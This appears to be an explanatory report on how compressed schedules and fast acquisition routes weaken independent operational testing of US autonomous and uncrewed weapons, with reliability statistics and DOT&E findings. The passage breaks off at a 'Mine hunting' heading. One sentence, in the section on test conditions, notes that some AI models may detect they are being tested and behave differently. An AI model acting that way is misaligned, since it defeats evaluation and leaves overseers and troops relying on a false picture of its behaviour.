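# How Compressed Development Timelines Erode Independent Testing of Autonomous Systems

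## How independent weapons testing works, and the routes around it

Independent weapons testing means that a new weapon is tested by people who do not build it, buy it, or answer to those who do. In the United States, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, or the test office) oversees this work. Its director tells the Secretary of Defense and Congress whether weapons work when ordinary troops use them. Four decades of its reports, together with government audits, make up the longest public record of what happens to outside testing when a new system has an early delivery date. Many of these systems are drones, robotic vehicles and other machines that do some of their work without a person at the controls.

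### Why Congress created the test office

Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, in 1983 after several weapons failed badly. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO, describes two of them. The M16 rifle jammed in combat, and one Marine said that after some fights as many as half the rifles had failed. The Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, never worked well enough for the Army to keep. In both cases, the service that wanted the weapon also evaluated it.

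In 1986 the office took on live fire testing, which means shooting real munitions at a vehicle or from a weapon to see what survives. The change followed a fight over the Bradley, an armored troop carrier. According to POGO, Air Force colonel James Burton spent years pressing the Army to fire antitank weapons at a Bradley loaded with the fuel and ammunition it would carry in battle.

The director's powers come from section 139 of title 10, the body of federal law on the armed forces. PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces the section with its latest amendments. The President appoints a civilian to the post, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party, and must give Congress the reasons for any removal. The director may give views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, send observers to any operational test, and see any Pentagon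 records the director considers necessary. The office is independent of every official responsible for acquisition (developing and buying equipment). Each January the director sends Congress a report, which must cover any waivers of agreed test requirements.

The director has no test force, however. Each military service has its own operational test agency, and the director approves the agency's plans, observes its tests and evaluates the results. The director only advises on developmental testing, in which the builder and the program office look for faults and check whether the system meets its specifications.

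In December 2025 Congress gave the director a new duty, listed first, to ensure that operational testing supports the acquisition system's objectives. Congress kept the guarantee of independence, but if speed ranks high among those objectives, a longer test is now harder for the director to justify.

The office reviews only the programs on its oversight list. The law puts programs above a cost threshold on the list, and the director may add others. POGO counted 251 programs flagged for operational testing in May 2025 and 152 in August, after the Secretary cut the office's staff by more than half.

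### One program from prototype to full production

Suppose the Navy wants a new uncrewed patrol aircraft and expects it to be expensive. The program counts as "major" if its projected cost is above $525 million for research, development and testing or $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars, according to *Middle-Tier Defense Acquisitions* (2023) by GAO, the audit arm of Congress.

The program manager, the official responsible for delivering the aircraft on time, has the most control over this process and makes the initial decision about how long the testers get. Under the Department of Defense instruction that governs these tests, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the manager sets up a working group with the testers and confirms a budget and schedule that leave room for testing. The schedule must include time to correct faults found in one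 round of tests before the next begins. Money and other resources must be in place 30 days before a formal test.

Contractor testing comes first. The company that builds the aircraft tests components and prototypes and generates the data, and the program pays through the development contract. In developmental testing, government staff from the program side then check the aircraft against its specifications and send it back for changes. The program manager still controls the budget and schedule. Operational testers may watch these events and reuse the results, but they must first agree on formal criteria for which data are good enough to use. They may also run operational assessments, which are early trials with pre-production aircraft, to warn the program manager of likely problems.

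Officials outside the program gain more control at initial operational testing. The Navy's operational test agency has trained crews fly realistic missions against realistic threats, using aircraft built the way the factory will build the rest. Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code sets the conditions. Testing cannot start until the director has approved the plan in writing, including its projected funding. The director also decides how many aircraft the Navy must buy for the test. The builder's employees may take part only in jobs they would do for the aircraft in combat, and a study based purely on computer simulation does not qualify as a test. But the money still comes from the program's own budget, so a program manager who is over cost and behind schedule must pay for and wait on a test that may make both problems worse.

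After the test, the director writes a report assessing whether the testing was adequate to support a judgement, and whether the aircraft is operationally effective (able to do its mission with typical users in realistic conditions) and operationally suitable (reliable, available, maintainable and safe enough to keep in use). The Secretary of Defense may attach comments, but Congress must receive the same text the Secretary did.

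Until Congress has that report, the Pentagon may not make the final decision to go beyond low-rate initial production, the first small batch. This restriction is the central check, but it has limits. By POGO's account, the first batch can already amount to a tenth of the total purchase. The director can hold up the decision until the evidence exists and make sure that Congress sees it, but cannot veto full production. The Secretary can order it, and Congress can pay for it, even when the report describes many serious deficiencies in the weapon, as happened with the F-35 fighter.

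Alongside operational testing, section 4172 of the U.S. Code requires live fire testing early enough for engineers to correct the design before production expands. The Secretary may waive the full test by certifying to Congress that it would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical" and providing a plan to evaluate the weapon some other way. The President may also suspend the section in time of war or mobilization. Section 4171 contains no such waiver for initial operational testing. Programs that avoid that testing usually do so because the section doesn't cover them or because they go into use before the requirement takes effect.

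In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the acting director, Carroll Quade, called for "more extreme measures" to reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. There is a good argument for this, since a fault costs less to fix in a prototype than in a finished aircraft. Less separation also means that independent evaluators will rely more on data from the builder or the program office.

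### The faster routes

#### Urgent operational needs

An urgent operational need is a commander's request for equipment that bypasses the normal process. The Department of Defense's instruction on urgent acquisition applies to equipment that can reach troops in less than two years, and the Department of the Air Force (2025) issued its own supplement in December 2025. Planning takes a few weeks, and development and production take months, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)*, a guide for Pentagon staff. The Department of Defense's (2021) directive on urgent needs also provides for interim solutions that offer less than the full capability.

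The cost ceilings for this route are $525 million for development and $3.065 billion for procurement, the same figures above which a program becomes major. An urgent program is therefore almost by definition too small to fall under section 4171. Unless the director designates it as a major program, it needs no initial operational test or report to Congress before production grows.

The program still undergoes some testing, though it normally skips the test master plan, the long document that lays out every test in a standard program. If the program is on the oversight list, its manager must still submit operational and live fire test plans to the test office for approval, but the Defense Acquisition University advises that a plan for one pre-deployment performance assessment is generally adequate. The services' operational testers often meet this requirement with a quick reaction assessment,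 a short test before an urgent deployment. Further assessment follows in the field.

The milestone decision authority, the official who approves each stage of a program, can grant "any appropriate waivers to statute or regulation". According to the Defense Acquisition University, the same official judges whether the equipment has had adequate review before it deploys, but needs the test office's concurrence if the program is on the oversight list. On paper, the office's director has more control over those programs than in the standard sequence. The director only monitors the rest, so a great deal depends on which urgent programs the director puts on the list.

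#### The middle tier of acquisition

Congress created this pathway in a defense law for fiscal year 2016, for systems mature enough to prototype or field within two to five years. GAO describes two versions. A rapid prototyping program has five years to field a prototype that works in an operational environment and leaves troops with something usable. A rapid fielding program uses proven technology and aims to begin production within six months and finish fielding within five years. The Pentagon generally exempts both from its traditional acquisition and requirements policies.

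Middle tier programs have no cost ceiling. One can exceed the dollar threshold for a major program and still, as GAO notes, not legally count as one. Section 4171 applies to major programs, so a middle tier weapon costing billions can reach production without an initial operational test, and nobody has to sign a waiver.

The main remaining check is the operational demonstration. If the system will go straight into service, the Department of Defense's test instruction requires testers to run the demonstration as if it were an initial operational test. If the program will move to another pathway first, the instruction requires only a preliminary evaluation, even though the demonstration may support an initial production decision. The instruction also generally excludes middle tier programs from follow-on testing, which checks whether earlier faults have been fixed.

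Under the test policy that the Defense Acquisition University cites, the director still approves operational test plans in writing for every program on the oversight list, as each pathway allows. But the duty to report to Congress before full production applies only if the director designates the program as a major one. Otherwise, the program's test results may appear in the test office's annual report or not at all.

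#### Use before full operational testing

A program on the standard route can also reach troops early, as the Navy's anti-torpedo system did. This requires no waiver, because section 4171 restricts production beyond the first batch, not use. But if the Pentagon decides to put a major program into operation, or to release procurement money for it, before the full-rate decision, the director must send Congress a report "as soon as practicable". Congress added this rule in 2006 and a similar one for live fire testing in 2008.

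This early fielding report comes after the decision it concerns, and the law sets no deadline in days. Its evidence usually comes from an operational assessment of the early version for the particular place where troops will use it. Full initial operational testing is still required, but troops may have relied on the system for months or years before it takes place.

#### The alternative test pathway of 2025

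The newest route goes further than the others. Section 218 of the December 2025 defense law, which PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* reproduces in full, requires the Secretary to set up an alternative test pathway. Programs on this pathway are exempt from the test master plan and from any operational test tied to a milestone, including the initial operational test under section 4171. Instead, the military service writes a single strategy that combines developmental and operational testing, and it collects data continuously, including from industry.

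The director cannot require a particular test plan or approve tests in advance. In return, the director gets unrestricted access to the raw data and must judge whether the program is learning fast enough and converging on a weapon that works. This could be a fair trade for a capable office with enough analysts, because software changes every few weeks and a single large test of one version reveals little about the version troops will have a year later. But analysts can only evaluate the data that someone chose to collect, and the director can no longer insist on a test that program officials would rather not run.

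It is unclear how many programs will take this route. According to War on the Rocks, the law gives some software and fast-moving programs access to the pathway but does not guarantee it. The text looks broader, since it covers programs for software and related hardware that began on or after the date of enactment, and any others the Secretary designates. A section of the Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027, as listed by Bill Sponsor, would revise the pathway again.

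### Autonomous systems and directive 3000.09

An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, senses its surroundings and chooses actions toward a goal without a person directing each one. A remotely piloted system, such as a drone that a crew steers over a radio link, is at the opposite end of the scale, with a person making nearly every important decision. Automated systems lie between the two. They respond to sensor readings by fixed rules, so the same input produces the same response, and a person may do no more than switch them on.

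A single machine can have different levels of autonomy for different functions. A drone may choose its own route, avoid obstacles by fixed rules, and leave every decision to fire to its crew. The military record covers all of these levels. The distinction matters for testing because a machine that chooses its own actions can do things in the field that nobody thought to try on the range.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Remotely operated armed drones are therefore semi-autonomous, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out. Other governments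 may define these terms differently, since there is no common international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Before fielding, a weapon must undergo rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic developmental and operational testing. The tests should show that it behaves as expected against an adaptive enemy, and that it breaks off the engagement or prompts for instructions when it cannot carry out the commander's intent. Later software changes require new tests to confirm that safety features still work.

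Most weapons that select their own targets also need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign the fielding approval, but the director of the test office does not. The deputy secretary can waive everything except the legal review for urgent military need, so programs under deadline pressure have an official way around this review too.

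A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The publication found that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch considers it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

The 2023 version still appears to be in force in early December 2026, although it is overdue for replacement. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on June 5, 2026 gave the Secretary 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. Whoever writes the update will have to decide how a requirement for realistic operational testing before fielding fits with a test pathway that exempts programs from operational tests at fixed milestones.

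### What a tester can lose

It is easy to claim that a short schedule weakens testing, and hard to check the claim until it is clear what the tester has lost. There are at least five possibilities:

- **Time:** the days that testers have with a representative system before someone decides to buy or field it.
- **Access:** the equipment, sites, records and raw data that testers can reach.
- **Coverage:** the share of relevant missions, threats and conditions that the tests include. A test can run for its full planned length and still take place only in good weather.
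- **Authority:** the formal power to approve a test plan or hold up a decision.
- **Influence:** whether the findings change what officials buy, fix or send into the field.

The director's access to data, authority over test plans, and influence on decisions can change separately. The 2025 pathway gives the director more access to data but removes authority over test plans. Early fielding keeps the full test but puts the report after the decision, when it is less likely to influence anything. With the F-35, the director kept full formal authority, but production went ahead anyway.

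Evidence could then answer two questions. When a program has a fixed early date, do its independent testers get less of any of the five than testers of similar programs without one? And do users later run into faults that the missing work would probably have caught? A fast program whose testers kept all five would count against the worry. So would slow programs whose testers lost just as much, because tests also shrink for other reasons, such as when money runs out or a test range is unavailable.

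## What a short test can and cannot show

Time is the easiest of these losses to quantify. Suppose a drone either completes a mission or fails, and testers fly it several times without a failure. The number of flights limits what they can conclude, and they can calculate that limit with simple algebra.

### How many clean trials are enough

The drone's reliability, R, is its chance of completing any one mission. If the outcome of one mission doesn't affect the others, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. A drone that completes nine missions in ten has a 73% chance (0.9³) of completing three in a row, so three clean flights do little to distinguish it from a perfect one.

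To do better, testers choose the reliability they want to show and make the test long enough that a drone at or below that level would probably fail at least once. The confidence level, C, expresses how probable. At 80% confidence, a drone with reliability R has at most a 20% chance of a clean run. In symbols, Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C. Taking logarithms of both sides, and reversing the inequality because ln(R) is negative, gives the number of trials:

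n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The success run theorem gives the number of trials a system must complete without a failure to show a given reliability at a given confidence. According to Jose (2023), it is one of the most common justifications for sample sizes in pass-or-fail testing. To show 90% reliability at 80% confidence, testers need 16 trials without a failure. To show 99% reliability at 95% confidence, they need 299. The higher reliability target cuts the permitted failure rate from one in ten to one in a hundred.

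Testers with a fixed number of trials can solve the formula for the failure rate instead. After n trials without a failure, the highest failure rate consistent with the results at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The table compares this bound with the chance that n trials would reveal a fault at least once.

| Trials | Upper bound on failure rate if all are clean | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10 fault | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 fault |
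|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 26% | 65% | 10% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 96% | 26% |
| 299 | 1.0% | over 99.9% | 95% |

Some tests are as small as the one in the first row, such as the Navy's three completed trials of its anti-torpedo system. Surgeons face the same problem with new operations, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives them a shortcut. After n operations without a particular complication, its rate could still be as high as 3/n. The paper restricts this rule to more than 30 patients. For three trials the rule gives a useless 100%, so small tests need the exact formula.

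Strictly, "80% confidence" describes how often the test would catch a drone that is less than 90% reliable. Many people would read it as an 80% chance that the drone is at least 90% reliable. Benedict showed in *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items* (1968), a report for NASA, that the difference is small for a system with no track record. If every failure rate was equally likely before the test, the same calculation applies with n + 1 in place of n, and 16 clean trials give an 83% chance that the drone is at least 90% reliable. A track record changes that chance. Telephone engineers developed the method in the 1920s to check shipments from manufacturing processes they already understood. Testers of a lightly modified version of a proven drone can reasonably accept fewer trials than testers of a new one.

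A test that permits no failures can also reject good systems. A drone with 95% reliability exceeds the 90% target but would fail the 16-trial test 56% of the time. Allowing one failure would reject fewer good systems, but testers would then need 29 trials to hold the same standard. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance for people who write test plans, distinguishes the consumer's risk of accepting a bad system from the producer's risk of having a good one rejected. The office sets no default for either. A short test makes it hard to keep both risks low, so builders of good systems also have a reason to want longer tests.

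### Getting more from each trial

Pass-or-fail testing takes many samples to demonstrate high reliability. Benedict calculated that showing 99.9% reliability at 70% confidence would take about 1,200 samples of a single-use explosive device. If engineers instead measured how far each sample was from failing, they might need only about six, but they would have to assume how those measurements vary across all the devices. Engineers can learn almost nothing from six samples about the rare extreme cases that cause failures, and Benedict warned that extrapolating to them could be "grossly misleading".

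Earlier test results can also save time. In a DOT&E example, a vehicle test allows one failure and has a 10% risk of accepting a bad vehicle. Using Bayesian statistics to combine earlier evidence with new results cuts the test from 7,780 miles to 2,940, and the risk of rejecting a good vehicle from 58% to 5%.

That saving depends on the quality of the earlier data. DOT&E wants the test plan to specify which conditions make outside data acceptable, and to score failures the same way in developmental and operational tests. It also warns planners not to pool and average all the results. Merging data from different environments is "very complicated", according to the National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015), and analysts must account for the differences explicitly. Much of the earlier data will also come from the builder or program office, which makes the shorter test less independent.

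For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of missions. Avery, Bell and colleagues (2016), in *DOT&E Reliability Course*, give the example of a radar that must have a 90% chance of running for 24 hours without a mission-ending failure. If its failure rate is constant, it must average 228 hours between such failures. Demonstrating that average with 80% confidence would take about 367 failure-free hours, or 15 days. Testing two radars at once would shorten this to eight days, but testers would not learn which parts start to wear out in the second week.

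Sometimes a test is long because the reliability requirement is too high. Avery and colleagues described a tactical vehicle whose buyers first asked for 6,600 miles between mission-ending failures, although the vehicle it was replacing managed about 1,200. They later reduced the figure to 2,400. Demonstrating the lower figure at 80% confidence takes about 3,900 miles without a failure, down from 10,600. A program manager who objects to a long test may therefore have good reason to question the requirement.

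All these figures assume that trials are independent and take place in conditions like those of actual use. Ten flights on one calm afternoon, with the same crew and software version, may provide little more evidence than a single flight. Easy conditions make a system look better than it is, while unusually harsh ones can make it look worse. Some AI models may also detect signs that they are being tested and behave differently.

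### A delay with a fixed end date

Suppose a program has 24 months to deliver a new drone, with 16 months for development and eight for testing. Development overruns by 25%, or four months. If the delivery date stays fixed, testing shrinks from eight months to four.

A 25% overrun has halved the testing time because development was twice as long as testing. In general, the share of testing lost is the percentage overrun multiplied by the ratio of development time to testing time. A 50% overrun here would leave no time for testing.

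Halving the development schedule can cut the number of complete test cycles by more than half. If it takes six weeks to find a set of faults, fix them and test the drone again, eight months allows five complete cycles and four months allows two.

These repair cycles also take time from the clean trials at the end. Each fix changes the drone, so flights before the fix are weaker evidence about the final version. Suppose the team wants 16 clean trials of the final version and can fly twice a week. Those trials take eight weeks, which leaves time for four repair cycles in the original schedule and one in the shortened schedule.

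Losing test cycles may do less harm than these figures suggest. Early cycles tend to uncover the most common faults, so later ones usually bring smaller improvements. Testers can also start before development ends, as long as the parts they test won't change much. But the faults left for later cycles tend to be rarer, and a short run of trials at the end is unlikely to catch them either.

### Covering the conditions of use

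Thirty successful flights in daylight are evidence only of how a drone performs in daylight. Testers also need to cover the other conditions it will meet, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Three factors with two settings each, such as day or night, calm or windy, and land or sea, make eight combinations. Twenty factors with three settings each make about 3.5 billion.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists ten factors for weather alone, including humidity and the angle of the sun. Terrain, bystanders, enemy action and friendly vehicles add many more. The department estimates that an autonomous system could easily encounter billions to trillions of combinations of these factors.

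Most of these combinations will teach testers nothing new. Designed experiments take advantage of this by varying several factors at once according to a plan. The following four flights, for example, include every pair of settings from the three factors above:

| Flight | Light | Wind | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Calm | Land |
| 2 | Day | Windy | Sea |
| 3 | Night | Calm | Sea |
| 4 | Night | Windy | Land |

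Each flight contributes to every comparison. The two night flights include one over land and one over sea, one in calm air and one in wind, so testers can compare them fairly with the two day flights. This approach saves more flights as the number of factors grows. Ten factors with two settings each make 1,024 combinations, but six flights can include every pair of settings for any two factors.

No such plan will find every fault. If the drone fails only at night, in wind and over the sea, these four flights will miss it, because none of them combines all three. A plan also can't include conditions that nobody thought of or that the test range can't provide. Each combination still needs repeated flights, too. Thirty clean flights in 30 different combinations put a useful limit on the average failure rate, but each combination has had only one trial, so the failure rate for any one of them,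 taken alone, could still be as high as 95%.

Cutting a designed experiment short can lose a disproportionate amount of information. If the team flies the four missions in the order shown and runs out of time after two, it will never have flown at night. Flying them in random order makes such a gap less likely but does not restore the lost comparisons. Planning the experiment also takes statistical expertise and time at the start. The Department of Defense expects programs to recover that time later through more efficient tests, but a team that is already late may be tempted to skip the planning.

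### What autonomy adds

A human operator can adapt a system to many conditions that testers did not foresee. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings. When crews needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out new techniques for using it. An autonomous system has no operator in continuous control to adapt it, so testers have to examine how well the system itself recognizes and responds to changed conditions.

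#### Learned behavior

A machine-learning system uses patterns learned from training data, not only rules written by engineers, and those patterns may differ from what its designers intended. In the Department of Defense's example, a vehicle that has supposedly learned to recognize stop signs might be stopping for a certain shade of red.

Testers of conventional equipment rely on results from some conditions to predict how it will behave in others. If a wing is safe at two speeds, physics gives engineers good reason to expect it to be safe at speeds in between. A learned component may have no such underlying model, so success in two situations is weaker evidence about a third that looks similar. The requirements may also be vague or incomplete, which makes it hard even to agree on what counts as a failure.

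The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study for the Department of the Air Force, calls it "a certainty" that AI models in service will meet conditions missing from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. A test office official told the study committee that the office's established test designs were insufficient for these systems and that it did not yet have equally reliable replacements. The official also raised the unresolved question of how much testing is enough.

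At the time, the test office had no formal Pentagon-wide guidance on testing AI. The Department of Defense partly filled this gap in December 2024 with a manual for operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. As issued, it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, until test methods for them mature.

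The manual's most important protection for independence is a set of test data that developers never see. If they had the data, they could tune the model to it, and a high score would be weak evidence of how the model handles anything new. The set must share no examples with the training data and must include unfamiliar situations. The operational testers keep it, and the program manager must give them access to the developer's training data and the model's technical specifications.

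Outside testers need that access because they did not build the model. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue that many test methods from AI research are inadequate for defense programs, where one organization develops the system and another tests it.

#### Software that keeps changing

Test results from one software version may not apply to the next. Suppose a team flies two trials a week and receives an update every six weeks, so each version gets at most 12 trials. Even if every trial succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on each version's failure rate never falls below 22%, however many years the program lasts.

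This calculation treats every update as a new system, which is too pessimistic for a minor change. The National Academies committee expected later versions to need shorter tests in most cases, depending on how much had changed. But it also agreed with the test office that any substantive AI update to a mission-critical or safety-critical system needs an operational test before troops receive it. This "mini-OT" could take place in a realistic simulation. Even retraining a model on the same data can produce a different model, according to the Department of Defense's manual.

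Some systems could keep learning after they enter service. The department's guidebook describes a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers would have to find out whether it now refuses to cross ordinary brown ground. A test result for such a machine shows only how it behaved at the time of the test. The manual therefore requires a plan for monitoring systems in use, with criteria that trigger further testing.

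Automation can make repeated testing much faster. The Pentagon considers modern test methods crucial to getting equipment to troops sooner, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). The National Academies committee heard about one developer on Project Maven, a military program that uses AI to analyze images, whose tools cut the evaluation of a new model from months to hours. This is strong evidence that some tests are needlessly slow. But the tools measured the model's accuracy in isolation, and the committee found that such methods did not yet fully address how a model affects the system around it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations. It recommends updating test safety rules to reflect the different risk to human life when a machine has no crew, which could make tests more efficient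 without making them less thorough.

#### Groups of vehicles and rare events

Vehicles that work well alone may fail together. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and any pair could get in each other's way or misread each other's signals. Larger groups can also behave in ways no pair would. Three missions with ten drones produce 30 flights but only three trials of the group. Even if all three go well, the 95% upper confidence bound on the group's failure rate is 63%.

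Rare failures are even harder to assess in a short test. To show at 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 missions, testers need 2,995 missions without one. At two missions a week, that would take almost 29 years.

Simulation can cover some of what a short live test cannot, and for some questions it is the only practical method. The Department of Defense describes simulators that run faster than real time and could put the software through trillions of scenarios, including collisions and enemy attacks that would be too dangerous to stage. The department still recommends using simulation to complement live testing rather than replace it, because a simulator that can run so many scenarios has to simplify each one.

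If the simulator gets fog wrong, a million runs in fog will repeat the same mistake. Testers have to compare its predictions with live trials, checking both the average result and how much the results vary. A program that turns to simulation because it has no time for live trials may therefore lack the data to check its simulator. The department recommends using government-owned simulators to keep them separate from the developer's goals. But these may still need access to the developer's software, which the program may have to negotiate in the contract. A detailed simulator also has a high upfront cost.

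## What the test office's annual reports show

The test office's latest annual report went to Congress on March 13, 2026 (DOT&E, 2026). It covers fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). Fewer systems than usual passed on two of the report's main measures. Either shorter schedules or chance could explain the drop, and the entries on individual systems are better evidence than the totals.

### The fiscal 2025 ratings

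DOT&E published 28 evaluations of individual systems that year. It rated the testing itself in 26 of them, finding it adequate in 16, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four. Where it had enough evidence, it also judged whether the system was operationally effective, operationally suitable and survivable (able to withstand attack, including cyberattack).

| Rating | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016–2024 | Chance of a gap at least this large, in the same direction, at the old rate |
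|---|---|---|---|
| Testing adequate | 16 of 26 (62%) | 185 of 280 (66%) | 38% |
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) | 21% |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) | 6% |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) | 12% |

The older adequacy figure combines two totals from DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024. The last column treats each system as an independent trial with the old pass rate, much as the previous section treated drone flights.

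Of the seven systems that fell short on effectiveness, four were partially effective. The office's reasons included failure to complete a main mission, poor reliability, and weak performance in some conditions troops would face. On suitability, eight of the 13 systems failed outright, compared with 58 of 159 over the previous nine years. The problems involved safety, training, low availability, and unreliable hardware and software.

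### How much the drop proves

The fall in effectiveness could easily be chance. If 53% of systems were still effective, a group of 11 would contain four or fewer effective systems about one time in five. Only a count of two or fewer would occur less than one time in 20. A single annual report therefore covers too few systems to reveal anything but a very large drop.

The fall in suitability is harder to dismiss, since a fall that large would occur by chance about six times in 100. But checking four measures makes it more likely that at least one will look unusual. In the previous year, seven of 12 systems were rated suitable, which was better than average. The rate for the two years combined was 40%, against 48% for fiscal 2016 to 2023.

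These calculations also assume that each year's systems are a random sample, which they are not. The office mostly evaluates programs as they approach a decision, so a few troubled programs finishing in the same year can lower that year's results. Its oversight list also shrank during fiscal 2025. The summary does not separate programs on fast routes from those on the standard route, so even a real decline would not show that speed caused it.

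A more basic problem with using pass rates as evidence about testing is that a compressed schedule can push them in either direction. Builders have less time to fix faults, which should lower the rate, but testers have less time to find them, which should raise it. The improvement in survivability could mean that weapons have become harder to attack, or that testers tried fewer attacks. The limitations that DOT&E listed for fiscal 2025 included networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testing.

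The adequacy ratings avoid this problem because they concern the test rather than the weapon. DOT&E called the fiscal 2025 results comparable to those of the previous nine years, which is true of the share of tests rated fully adequate. But the share rated outright inadequate rose from 10% (24 of 252) in fiscal 2016–2023 to 19% (10 of 54) in the two years since. If the earlier rate still held, the chance of ten or more inadequate ratings among 54 tests would be about 3%. The increase is worth watching, but the comparison deserves some caution because it singles out one category after the results are known.

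### Early fielding and missing verdicts

Two findings relate more directly to early delivery dates. The first is the office's list of reasons for rating tests inadequate or only partially adequate. "Lack of operational testing prior to early fielding" is listed first for fiscal 2025, and a similar phrase was first the year before. The office doesn't say how many tests each reason affected, so the first reason may not be the most common. Other reasons, such as poor simulations and the limits of test ranges, had less to do with dates.

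An Army guided rocket shows how little testing can accompany a fielding decision. The Army approved the first fielding of one version of its extended-range rocket in January 2024. The next month, the Army carried out one mission of the planned operational test, with two rockets. Even if both worked perfectly, the rocket's true failure rate could be as high as 78%, by the formula in the previous section. DOT&E found the testing to date insufficient to assess the rocket with statistical confidence.

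In ten of the 28 reports, early fielding or early operational testing produced too little data for a full judgement, so the office could comment only on the system's progress toward being effective, suitable or survivable. Seven of the 28 were early fielding reports, up from six the year before.

The pass rates exclude systems without a verdict. A weapon that goes to troops with almost no testing doesn't count as a failure in the table above, because the office has no basis for failing it. The figure of four effective systems out of 11 therefore covers only the better-tested part of the group.

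The office also seems to be judging effectiveness less often. In fiscal 2016 to 2023, it made 154 judgements of effectiveness and 252 ratings of test adequacy, or 61 judgements per 100 ratings. In the next two years it made 24 and 54, or 44 per 100. The mix of reports may explain part of the change, since some cover only cyber defenses or live fire and were never meant to include a judgement of effectiveness. In eight of the fiscal 2025 reports, the office did not plan to judge at least one of the three qualities, because an earlier report had covered it or it was out of scope.

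Early fielding can still leave troops better off. In November 2024, DOT&E wrote an early fielding report on the Navy's new jamming pod, which disrupts enemy radar from beneath an aircraft. The Navy finished the full operational test a month later. DOT&E found the pod at least as effective as the one it replaces against the threats in the test. But it was too unreliable to be suitable, so crews who received it early had to deal with a maintenance problem.

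The fiscal 2024 summary gives separate figures for one fast route, the middle tier of acquisition. The services had approved 97 programs for it, and DOT&E reviewed the test strategies of 45. It certified 37 as appropriate and rejected eight, mainly because they lacked the resources for realistic tests. DOT&E could not review the other 52 strategies because they were either unfinished or unavailable to it. The office doesn't say how many programs were withholding a strategy and how many had yet to finish one.

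The office rarely refuses outright where it does have authority. In fiscal 2025 it approved 87 individual test plans and disapproved one. It also approved 28 broader test strategies and master plans and disapproved one. Both refusals concerned money and other resources for checking simulations. More often the office approved a document with conditions, such as adding test events or covering arctic and tropical environments. An approval is therefore weak evidence that the testers got everything they wanted.

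### Uncrewed systems in the 2024 and 2025 reports

#### Air-launched effects

The Army's air-launched effects are small drones that an aircraft releases in flight to find enemy air defenses or act as decoys. They can work alone or in a swarm that divides up its own tasks. The Army began the program on the middle tier route, and the test office put it on oversight in February 2023. An operational demonstration was due in the summer of 2024.

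The Army canceled that demonstration because the technology was immature. According to DOT&E's 2024 entry on the program, *Future Unmanned Aircraft System*, the office had still not approved a test strategy and could make no assessment. The vendor led the only notable trial, in September 2024, in which the drone launched from a helicopter, accepted new tasks in flight and landed itself. The Army extended the program from three years to five and moved the demonstration to the summer of 2026.

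In July 2025 the program moved to the urgent pathway for fiscal 2025 to 2027, and DOT&E removed it from oversight that month because of the change. The office had overseen the program for more than two years without evaluating an operational test. An immature drone caused the first delay, so a longer schedule might have produced a useful demonstration in 2026. The office now has no role in deciding what testing comes next.

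#### The Triton

The MQ-4C Triton, a large Navy surveillance drone, is on the standard route. Its full operational test was due to begin in January 2023, but DOT&E did not approve the plan. Intercepting enemy signals is one of the drone's main jobs, and faults in the equipment that does this made a realistic test impossible.

The Navy declared the Triton ready for use that July anyway. It has since fielded five more configurations without operationally testing any of them. As of the fiscal 2025 report, the drone's effectiveness at its primary signals missions was still unknown, and the Navy had no reliable way to extract the data needed to assess it. The office judged that an earlier configuration would probably not be reliable enough to keep up the planned pace of operations.

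The Triton drone wasn't ready to be tested, so a longer test period would not have solved this. The date did affect the Navy's decision to use it. Congress had barred the Navy from retiring its older crewed surveillance aircraft until it had replacements at least as capable. The DoD Inspector General (2025) found that the Navy fielded the Triton and retired the older aircraft without the initial operational test. The Navy therefore gave up its fallback before independent testers had established that the Triton worked.

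#### Mine hunting

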